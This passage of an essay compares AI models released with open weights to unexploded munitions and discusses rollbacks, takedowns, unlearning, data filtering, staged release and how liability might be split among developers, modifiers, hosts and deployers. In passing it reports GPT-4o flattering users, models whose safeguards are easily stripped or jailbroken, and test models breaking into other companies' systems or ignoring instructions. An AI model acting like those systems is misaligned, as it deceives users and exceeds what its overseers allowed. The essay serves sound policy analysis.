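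Teams first clear places that pose a serious humanitarian risk. In an emergency, they often do a surface clearance, removing only the munitions they can see. This is quick, but residents tend to assume the land is safe and go back to work on it. The authorities may then give the slower search below ground a low priority or drop it. GICHD reports that in Kosovo many surface clearances left hazardous areas behind, some for years, poorly recorded and unmarked.

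Deminers normally blow up a munition where they find it, which destroys it for good. Almost nothing people can do about a published AI model is as final.

### Undoing the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update is about as good as clearing gets. The company released the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had it back and that paid users would follow, hopefully within hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of active users at 500 million.

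Most of the deminers' steps were trivial here. OpenAI ran every copy, so it didn't need to search for them, and it hardly needed to set priorities because one change would reach everybody. It had the staff and the machines. Only noticing the fault took real effort, and users did much of that by complaining.

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had an earlier, better version to restore. If the fault had been in GPT-4o since its first release, the company would have had to train a correction, which takes longer, or switch the model off in the meantime. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was still testing new fixes, so restoring the old version mainly gave it time to work on them.

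The rollback also couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice, such as quitting a job. A company that can identify the affected conversations could at least write to those users, whereas an army can rarely contact people who have walked through a minefield.

### Taking down Stable Diffusion 1.5

The American company Runway published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Its developers had trained it on the picture collection that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. David Thiel of Stanford University, who found the material, recommended in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures.

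In late August 2024, Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face, along with everything else on its page there. It gave no public explanation, so the recommendation may not have been the reason. Another Hugging Face account offered the same weights on a page labeled as a mirror of the deleted one. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone entered the new address.

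There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many people used the model before and after its withdrawal. The adult derivatives that Kamachee and colleagues counted more than a year later don't show how use changed, because many of them were probably made before the withdrawal.

A later ban gives a better idea of what removal achieves. When one hosting site banned models of real people, its users organised an archive that restored about one model for every seven celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on the site. The archivists probably saved the popular models first, and nobody can count the private copies, so downloads may have fallen by much less than six-sevenths. But most of the banned files became harder to find, which matters because teenagers make many of these pictures.

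Taking a model off a platform is like surface clearance. It is quick and easy and removes what people can see, but it carries the same danger that everybody will consider the matter closed. Runway's empty page gave a firm like D no reason to stop using its own copy. C could have replaced the files with a notice listing the hashes of the withdrawn versions, the reason for the withdrawal and a safer alternative. A deployer whose software suddenly fails to load a model will check that page, so a withdrawal may be the only time a warning reliably reaches people who never read model cards.

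How much the platforms can achieve also depends on the model's size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only about a billion weights and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Very few people can run that at home, so most of its users would lose access if every company that rents it out stopped. But a host in another country might then offer it to win those customers.

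### Repairs that nobody has to install

As Tse and colleagues point out, a corrected version works only if people downstream adopt it. The hospital with the faulty X-ray model would want the corrected version, though it might first have to test it on its own scans. B would not want a corrected version, because B's users came for what the correction removes.

Derivatives are a further problem because correcting the original model doesn't change them. Nine days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. If Z.ai had found a serious fault on the tenth day, the makers of all 40 would have had to redo their work. Redoing a compressed version mostly means rerunning a program. Redoing a fine-tuned version requires the original fine-tuning examples and some more computing time, and its maker may have lost interest by then.

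Unlearning is an attempt to repair the model itself. The developer trains it further so that it answers badly on a dangerous subject, such as growing a pathogen, but still performs well on everything else. However, the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite work in which attackers recovered it by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the subject. Others recovered it by editing the model's internal signals as it ran. Anyone who has the weights can generally remove safeguards added after training, and can do so easily. Even if unlearning does remove the knowledge, a user can put the missing information into the prompt, and a capable model will use it.

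Unlearning is more promising for a hosted model, because users can't access the weights to edit them. For an open-weight model, it is useful only before release. After that, it just produces another replacement version, and the people the developer most wants to install that version are the least likely to do so.

Some researchers propose encrypting the weights so that a processor can run them only with an authorised key, which the developer could later refuse to issue. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model. Even if it worked, the cassava farmers' phones would have to contact a key server from places with no signal, and the hospital would need the developer's permission to keep reading scans. One person could also defeat the scheme by extracting a decrypted copy. Another proposal is to train risky abilities into a separate part of the model that the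 developer can leave out of the public release. So far, researchers have shown this only with small models.

### Protecting people from a model nobody can reach

Sometimes it is easier to strengthen whatever the model threatens than to find every copy of the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of trusted defenders an early version of its Mythos model, which could break into software on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, no copy of any model can exploit it.

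People neglect software updates too, so this defence also has an adoption problem. But the incentives are better, because a hospital that ignores an update risks being hacked itself, whereas D puts E at risk rather than itself if it ignores a warning about B's model.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Z.ai also used its model to look for flaws, and by August it had found 2,436 of them in 269 software projects, according to baeke.info (2026). It had published 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, presumably so that the projects' maintainers could repair them first. Some repairs may have been ready when Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. But other people could probably then use the model to find many of the same flaws, so keeping them secret gave much less protection.

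For biological weapons, the equivalent of a software update is screening DNA orders at the point of sale. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which works no matter which model the customer consulted. Tse and colleagues include this screening among the defences they consider when judging how much risk a society can absorb. The X-ray fault has an even simpler remedy, since the hospital can have a doctor read every small child's scan until it gets a better model. This takes some staff time but can start the same day.

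Deepfakes are much harder to defend against. E can ask platforms to block a particular picture, which they can recognise by its hash or a similar code. Each new picture will have a different code, so most of the work falls on E, who did the least to cause the problem but has to see or hear about each picture and then report it.

### Fewer duds, fewer faulty models

Preventing remnants is cheaper than finding them. If an army fires 100,000 shells, a 30% failure rate leaves 30,000 duds in the ground, while a 2% rate leaves 2,000. The lower rate cuts the hazard by 93% before the war is over, which no clearance programme does.

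Protocol V nevertheless leaves prevention voluntary. Article 9 encourages each member to minimise future remnants, taking account of its situation and capacities, and says that members may exchange information about good practice. GICHD advises states to make live-fire tests realistic, because tests in ideal conditions usually give very different results from combat. It also advises them to train the people who handle munitions and to record when each batch was made and how it has been stored. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets a stricter rule, requiring states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The ICRC's guide to that review treats failure rates as relevant.

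In a fairly close counterpart to live-fire tests, an AI developer can attack its own model as an abuser would before releasing the weights, fine-tuning it for harm and measuring what it can then do. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary because testing a model with its safeguards intact gives only a lower limit on the danger. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed, so a developer can't assume that last year's results still hold. For latent defects, realistic testing means, for example, trying the X-ray model on small children before selling it to a children's ward.

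### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The closest AI equivalent of a more reliable shell is a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with the relevant documents filtered out. A first pass picked out documents with suspicious terms, and a second program checked those more closely to select which to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, although, as Casper and colleagues note, it also removed many harmless documents.

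The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this well, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards after the original training.

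That is a strong result, but it is weak evidence of how well filtering would hold up against a determined state. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, the heaviest of these attacks needs less than half a day on one modern AI processor. Finding the right text is harder, because 300 million tokens would fill more than two thousand books. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may get back a good part of what the filter removed.

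Results from other studies are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from them that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. One team found that the filtering applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they filtered or how.

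Hacking may be the worst case for this approach, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, and all its improvement came from later training. Z.ai trained it to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not intended this. Filtering the original training text would have done little to prevent it, since the model learned by practising.

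So filtering training data works against some hazards but not others. It might have made Stable Diffusion 1.5 much less able to generate abuse images, but it would not have helped the X-ray model, which needed more scans of children in its training data.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

A developer can also prevent some harm by releasing a model in stages. It first gives access to a few outsiders, then to customers of its own service, and publishes the weights last. It can still withdraw the model at any point before it publishes the weights.

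On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. The company published the weights on 28 August. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only for organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

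According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. (Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge.) The same report describes three protections that Z.ai added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, of which only the last is part of the weights.

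The most informative public tests came after the weights were released. On 17 September, a US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but the finding is specific enough for others to check. A month later, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model the firm had tested (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

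These results appeared 20, 32 and about 60 days after the release. A two-month delay would have let Z.ai see nearly all of them in time to change its decision, though it might well have released the model anyway. A two-week delay is better than none, but when a company announces the length of the delay at the start, outsiders can't tell whether any test result would have changed the outcome. If none would have, the delay gave the partners a head start without protecting the public.

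The case for a short delay is that defenders also need good models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Some of the alarm may also be exaggerated. In July, the American and British safety institutes tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 41 hacking tasks, and it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models, tested without safeguards, did so on an average of 20 tasks. In Z.ai's tests on the same tasks, GLM-5.3 did considerably better than Kimi K3 but was still well behind those closed models.

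A head start has some value if defenders use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This lag is roughly how long software makers have between when a closed model can first exploit a certain kind of flaw and when anyone can download a model that can do the same. Z.ai's two weeks added little to that time.

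### What somebody can still do, and until when

| Kind of system | What is possible after release | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Model that its developer runs as a service | Restore an earlier version, correct the model or switch it off, for every user | As long as the developer runs it |
| Very large open-weight model | Cut off most users, if the companies that rent it out agree | Until a smaller model can do the same, or one host refuses |
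| Small open-weight model | Make it harder to find, and offer a corrected version to those who want it | Indefinitely, but private copies remain |
| Model inside a product, such as a doll | Update or recall the product | As long as a manufacturer exists and can reach the owners |
| Any model, wherever its copies are | Strengthen whatever it threatens | Indefinitely, but best before release |

Full clearance, meaning that no working copy remains, is realistic only for the hosted model and perhaps for the doll, and for the hosted model only while nobody leaks or publishes its weights. Open weights can only be made harder to get, much as a shell that can't be destroyed can be fenced off. This is still worth doing, because a model that takes an evening to find and install will hurt fewer people than one that takes a minute, but somebody has to keep restricting access as new copies appear.

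Speed matters most in the first days after an open-weight model is released. GLM-5.3 had 410,074 downloads from Hugging Face in its first nine days, about 45,000 a day. Automated systems made an unknown share of these downloads, and one well-placed copy is enough to start the model spreading again. But a developer that finds a serious fault on the first evening, and has already agreed with the platforms how to take the files down, could keep the model from most of the people who would have downloaded it that week. After a month, taking the files down would mostly inconvenience people who came to the model late.

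## Who should bear the duty

A developer can take a dangerous model down on the evening of its release only if it has planned for this with the platforms, and few will plan for it until it is clear whose job it is. In a framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published together in November 2026, Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The question had practical importance for Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.3 less than three months earlier.

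Those who do answer usually assign the duty to whoever released the model, whoever controls it now, or whoever could reduce the harm most cheaply. In the photo-app case, the duty would fall on A based on release and mainly on C and D based on control. Based on cost, it could fall on any of them.

### The developer chose to release it

A chose to publish its model's weights when it could have offered the model as a service and kept the power to correct it. It knew that it could never get the weights back and that some people would strip out the safeguards. E and others like her bear the risk without having agreed to it, and many of them gain nothing from the model. People who knowingly expose others to a lasting danger for their own purposes have a duty to those others to repair it. A therefore has this duty, however many people handled the model afterwards.

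*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) called such a release an "irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Some lawyers would turn this argument into a rule of strict liability, under which people pay for the harm an activity causes even if they were careful. The usual examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals, where some danger remains whatever precautions people take. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI the same way.

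The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a detailed law for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Under the act, a company that publishes the weights of a leading model would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its derivatives cause within five years. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several leading developers had contributed to the model, victims could claim the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer could then recover shares from the others.

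*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a company's laboratory. It adds that big developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that can't test or fix the model. The point about evidence is a little weaker for models with open weights, which outsiders can at least examine.

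The bill would not help E, because one fake picture is not a catastrophe. It works mainly through the prospect of having to pay, which gives a developer a reason to prevent harm. A state's attorney general could also ask a court for an order against the developer, but the bill itself does not require the developer to warn anyone or keep track of derivatives. Its five-year limit on liability is also short for latent harm. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was probably too small for the bill to cover, but under the same limit its developer's liability would end in October 2027.

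The argument from release assumes that A acted for its own purposes, which is open to challenge. A probably hoped to profit somehow, but the cassava farmers benefit too. Public benefit doesn't cancel A's debt, just as a city that builds a useful road still compensates the family whose house it knocks down. But the road example suggests that everyone who benefits should share the cost, as taxpayers do, and A is only one of them.

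The argument also assumes A knew of the danger. The developer of the X-ray model may have tested it properly and still missed the fault with small children. Supporters of strict liability would make the developer pay regardless. Anyone who thinks developers owe repair only for risks they knowingly took would have to excuse this one, even though its mistake reached nine hospitals.

### Does B's wrongdoing let A off?

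Between A's release and E's injury, B removed the safeguards and somebody used D's app to make a fake nude picture. Both acted freely. People don't normally blame a knife maker for a stabbing. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, takes this view of open-source code in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es. He argues that if someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, not the Drupal project.

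This defence works when misuse is rare or hard to predict, but not when the likelihood of misuse was the main reason not to act. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a bar can't excuse it by pointing out that a drunk customer pulled the trigger.

A's image model is somewhere between the knife and the gun. Most derivatives of such models appear innocent, but A could be nearly certain that somebody would remove the safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which doing so cost less than $0.20. (The model was a closed one that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, so companies that sell fine-tuning can't claim surprise either.)

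Harris would make developers liable for all "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That test is too broad on its own, because the developer of any good image model can foresee that someone will use it to make a fake nude. It becomes more reasonable if liability also depends on how likely and how serious the misuse was, and on whether the developer skipped an obvious precaution, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data.

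Responsibility can also come in degrees. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) compares a developer's training of a model to a child's upbringing, and a user's prompts to specific instructions from a teacher or a friend. On this view, a user who gives a bad instruction takes on much of the responsibility for what follows, but the developer keeps some of it.

Besides, guilt matters less for some duties than for others. If burglars steal poison from a pharmacy, the pharmacist isn't guilty of what they do with it, but we would still expect the pharmacist to tell the police what is missing. Similarly, A should tell C and D which versions are dangerous, because doing so requires little effort and B's guilt doesn't excuse A from it.

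A developer is still responsible for testing its model even if others can easily remove the safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be strange if that plan exempted Meta from tests it would otherwise have to run.

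### Duty follows control

According to the philosophical principle "ought implies can", nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A can't correct the copies of its model or even find most of them. But C can delete B's page, and D can add a filter or shut down the app. The duty to repair therefore falls on those who still control a copy, and A is obliged to do only what it still can.

Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who then hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision. For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release, and platforms for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Firms like D would be responsible for how they deploy the model, and users for deliberate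 misuse.

Other writers divide the work similarly. In 2024, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, mapped the open-model supply chain and listed developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers as separate parties, each with its own means of acting. Tse and colleagues, who cite this list, conclude that each party needs its own procedures for managing risk.

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft published in July, companies that defend open weights acknowledge that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, but they don't say who should deal with a released model once someone has shown that it causes harm.

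More than 230 organisations signed, including Hugging Face, Mistral and Runway. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, while Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then denied wanting a ban. Buytaert reports that Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

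The principle of control can also protect small firms from large ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of an AI system does not make the company responsible for layers it can't control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes software providers that have shifted risk management onto their users, and warns that this works badly when the users lack practical control. So A could not make D responsible for everything just by writing that into its licence.

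Control is a poor guide to who should bear the duty to repair when the person in control is the problem. B controls the modified version and likes it as it is. An abuser with a private copy has complete control of that copy. The duty may correctly lie with them, but saying so doesn't get either system repaired.

### Can a developer escape by giving up control?

Suppose the company behind the X-ray model had offered it only as a service when it discovered the missed fractures, and correcting the model would have been expensive. If the company then published the weights and closed the service, it could no longer correct the copies in use. If people can't owe what they can't do, it would also no longer have a duty to correct them, and a rule that lets a company end its duty by making the hazard permanent can't be right.

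A man who gambles away borrowed money still owes it, though his inability to pay limits what the lender can usefully demand. Likewise, E and the hospitals can't usefully demand that A recall every copy, but they can still ask for the next best thing, such as information, a corrected version or a contribution to the cost of repairs.

Most developers who publish a model's weights aren't trying to avoid a duty. Their loss of control over the model is also what lets a hospital run it on its own computers and keep its patients' records private. It would be unfair to treat that loss itself as an offence.

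Specifying when the duty applies resolves much of the disagreement. Buytaert concedes that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". If duty depends on control, A's heaviest duties fall before release, when it can still test the model under attack, filter the training data and agree on an emergency plan with C. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly propose that developers open up advanced models in stages, as evidence of safety allows.

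MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail their safety assessments, but Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

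The argument from capacity aims to reduce harm at the lowest cost, regardless of who is to blame. Usually one party, which legal economists call the least-cost avoider, can prevent a given harm more cheaply than anyone else. If that party has to pay for all of the harm, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever deploys a model should be liable for what it does, regardless of fault. It claims that regulation has worked best when it gives full responsibility to "the single party most capable of preventing harms", because that party then invests in safety rather than in paperwork that shifts the blame. Google would be liable for the actions of the open-weight model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its machines, as would a person who ran DeepSeek at home for the actions of that model.

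Readers of the essay objected that a developer that publishes its weights and lets others run them would escape liability, so the rule might encourage the release of the riskiest models. The essay's author replied that customers would then rather pay a company such as Anthropic to run a model and carry the risk. Both effects are plausible, and it isn't obvious which would be larger. Another reader pointed out that deployers could set up a shell company with no assets to take the blame. But one reader saw an advantage in no-fault liability. Ordinary negligence law can punish a company for having looked for a danger and found it, while under no-fault liability the company is liable whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has no such reason to avoid looking.

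In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable. He was writing after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, which OpenAI reportedly did not realise for nearly a week. He admits that courts have traditionally treated only activities that risk physical harm as ultrahazardous.

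These proposals have very different results for E. She could claim from D under the no-fault essay's proposal. She might claim from D and the user under Porcaro's rule, if a court accepted that humiliation was the right kind of harm. She could claim from nobody under the Future of Life Institute's bill, which would exempt C and D completely even after a catastrophe and leave other laws to deal with them. Advocates of "strict liability for AI" agree that the victim shouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they disagree about almost everything to do with who pays.

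The weak point in the argument from capacity is its assumption that a single party is best placed to act. In the X-ray case, the developer can find the fault most easily, because one investigation covers every copy, but the hospital can most easily protect the next child by having a doctor read the scan. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why different parties have these abilities: users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about failures discovered further up the chain, and nobody controls the whole chain.

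Assigning the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most easily can also give a repugnant answer. E might be able to prevent the fake picture with very little effort by removing every photograph of herself from the internet. Hardly anyone thinks she has a duty to do so. Capacity is a sensible way to divide work among people who already have some responsibility for the hazard, but it can't be used to identify them.

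### How much power hosts should have

Platforms are often the easiest place to act, and American politicians have noticed. On 30 July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about its Spaces, pages where visitors can use a model in a web browser. Her letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress published, relies on tests by the watchdog AI Forensics. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a clothed woman in an image when given a six-word prompt. Of the nearly 500 Spaces the watchdog reviewed, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked users' prompts.

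AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and more than 80% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These figures come from one watchdog's pages and may not be typical, but they make it hard for a host to call such misuse unforeseeable.

Hugging Face reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what it had tried, and how it divides the job of preventing misuse among itself, the operator of each Space and the model's developer. A host has a better excuse for failing to prevent misuse when people download files and run them elsewhere than when they use a tool on its own site.

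A duty on hosts also gives them power. If a host faces a penalty for leaving up a dangerous model but none for deleting a harmless one, it will delete whatever looks doubtful. That could include a medical model trained on images of naked bodies, or an unsafe derivative that researchers need to test defences. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, so it would probably leave many of these decisions to software.

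MacCarthy thinks a ban could work at platforms and cloud companies, because most people need one of them to get or run a large model. Gomes replies that restrictions can drive people towards places where nobody can supervise them. His evidence includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips. Both examples show that some people get around restrictions, but neither shows that restrictions fail to reduce use. After a hosting site banned models of real people, users organised an archive that restored only about one in seven of the celebrity models.

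A reasonable compromise is to require a host to act on specific evidence about a specific file, give the uploader its reasons, and let someone else hear an appeal. A host that also runs the model could be required to filter requests. A host that only rents out computers should not have to inspect everything its customers run, because it would then be monitoring hospitals and journalists too.

### Would developers stop releasing models?

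Strict liability normally works through prices. A blasting company, for example, charges its customers enough to cover the expected cost of accidents. A developer that gives its model away cannot do this. Alibaba could perhaps cover the cost from its other businesses, but a small non-profit might stop publishing models.

How serious this is depends on the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and exempts universities. In 2023, Harris suggested several criteria for a higher-risk group, including a training cost above $100,000 and a size above 10 billion weights. A model would need to meet only one of them, and today those two would include many ordinary models.

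The legal scholar Kevin Frazier contends that US state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues against him. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would partly answer Frazier's objection, since the developer of a weak model would need little cover. But insurance can't replace liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work alone.

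Insurance also has an upper limit. As Noema points out, a company that caused a million deaths would go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone, so the prospect of causing even more harm would give it no further reason to be careful. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect if they end up paying more for insurance against injury than the added safety is worth to them.

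These objections are serious if A must pay for everything, but much weaker if A only has to publish a list of known faults and read its mail. Those tasks take a few days a year, which would deter only a developer that saw little value in the release.

### What A would be under Protocol V

States had a similar argument when they negotiated the treaty. *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* (Maresca, 2004) reports that each party had historically been responsible only for ordnance on its own territory. The ICRC, where Maresca worked as a lawyer, proposed that those who use munitions should either clear what remains or provide the help needed to do so. Some delegations thought the affected state had to keep the main responsibility, and an early draft asked parties only "to cooperate" outside the territory they controlled. A late American proposal led to the final wording, in which whoever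 controls the land clears it and whoever used the munitions assists where feasible.

A's duties under those rules would depend on its role. If A is a manufacturer, it has no direct duty, and a government can at most require it to build a reliable product. That role fits A well while it is training the model but not on the day of release, because no army or other customer decided to publish the weights.

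If A is a **user**, it must record what it released, share that information and, where feasible, help with money, equipment, advice or people. Publishing a model resembles firing a weapon in one important way, since A sends the model into places it doesn't control and can't recall it. But an army fires to damage its target, whereas A hopes its model will be useful to the people who receive it.

A also resembles a party that abandoned its ordnance, because it leaves the weights where others can pick them up and no longer controls them. Such a party must record and report what it left but, on a literal reading of Article 3, need not help to clear it. Calling A an abandoner instead of a user would therefore free it from the duty to help, even though E's injury would be the same. The label also doesn't quite fit, because abandoned ordnance is by definition unused, while A publishes its model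 for people to use.

The closest role may be that of a state that gives shells to an ally but neither fires nor abandons them. The United Nations text deals with such suppliers in only one line of its voluntary annex, which recommends high reliability standards in "transactions and transfers" of ordnance. So the treaty's categories can't settle what A owes.

The reason for the user's duty is more helpful than the label. An army that sent a hazard into someone else's territory should help remove it, even if it can't go in and do the work. That reason also applies to A, and even more strongly to B, who in effect armed the model before passing it on and still controls an upload. D controls the place where the harm happens, like the government that holds the valley.

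### Dividing the work among A, B, C and D

Under the treaty's division of duties, those in control would do the repairs. D would filter requests or close the app, C would take down B's version, and B would delete the upload. A released the model without keeping control of it, so A would inform and assist the others.

The division needs two changes before it suits AI. The government in the valley has a reason to act because it wants its fields back, but D earns money from the app and B likes the model as it is, so someone must be able to compel them to act. "Where feasible" would also let A decide how much to help, so A needs a list of specific tasks instead. The table lists proposed tasks for all four, with the strongest objection to each.

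| Who | Task | Proposed duty | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Record | Publish the version, hashes and known hazards at release, and leave a copy with someone else | A list of hazards helps abusers choose a model |
| A | Warn | Keep an address for reports, and alert platforms and known deployers to serious faults | A must keep staff on a model that earns nothing |
| A | Repair | Offer a corrected version and technical advice | The most dangerous users won't install it |
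| A | Pay | Contribute when it skipped a reasonable precaution or neglected the tasks above | Free releases bring in no money to pay with |
| B, modifier | Record | Name the original model and describe the changes | B can stay anonymous and lie |
| B | Warn | Pass on A's warnings and disclose missing safeguards | The disclosure works as an advertisement |
| B | Repair | Correct or delete the upload | Others already have copies |
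| B | Pay | Compensate victims if B removed safeguards deliberately | B probably has little money |
| C, host | Record | Keep hashes, download totals and links between models | The records could grow into files on users |
| C | Warn | Show warnings on derivatives, and leave a notice where it removes a model | False matches would stigmatise harmless models |
| C | Repair | Restrict files on specific evidence, and filter the models it runs | One company decides what millions can download |
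| C | Pay | Pay if it ignored good evidence | C will delete anything doubtful |
| D, deployer | Record | Log which version it ran and when | D may not know what B's model really is |
| D | Warn | Report incidents and tell people whose results may be wrong | Reports invite lawsuits, so D may avoid looking |
| D | Repair | Add a filter, switch models or shut down | A mostly useful service may disappear |
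| D | Pay | Compensate the victim first, then recover shares from the others | D pays for faults it could not see |

The objection to making D pay is strong, but E can find D and may never find A or B. Letting her claim from D first spares her the search, and D can then pursue the others. Whoever made the picture should pay before any of them, if anyone can identify that person.

B's duties assume that B meant to remove the safeguards. People can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues point out that standard tests often miss the change. A hobbyist who accidentally weakened them while teaching a model to paint landscapes should correct the uploaded model once they learn of the fault, but it would be harsh to make them compensate E.

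The shares also depend on the kind of harm. In E's case, two people did wrong after A's release, so A's share of the compensation should be small unless A was careless. With the X-ray model, nobody downstream did anything wrong. The hospital still has to recheck its old scans, because only the hospital has them, but it has a much stronger claim to have the developer pay for the work.

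## What the law now requires after release

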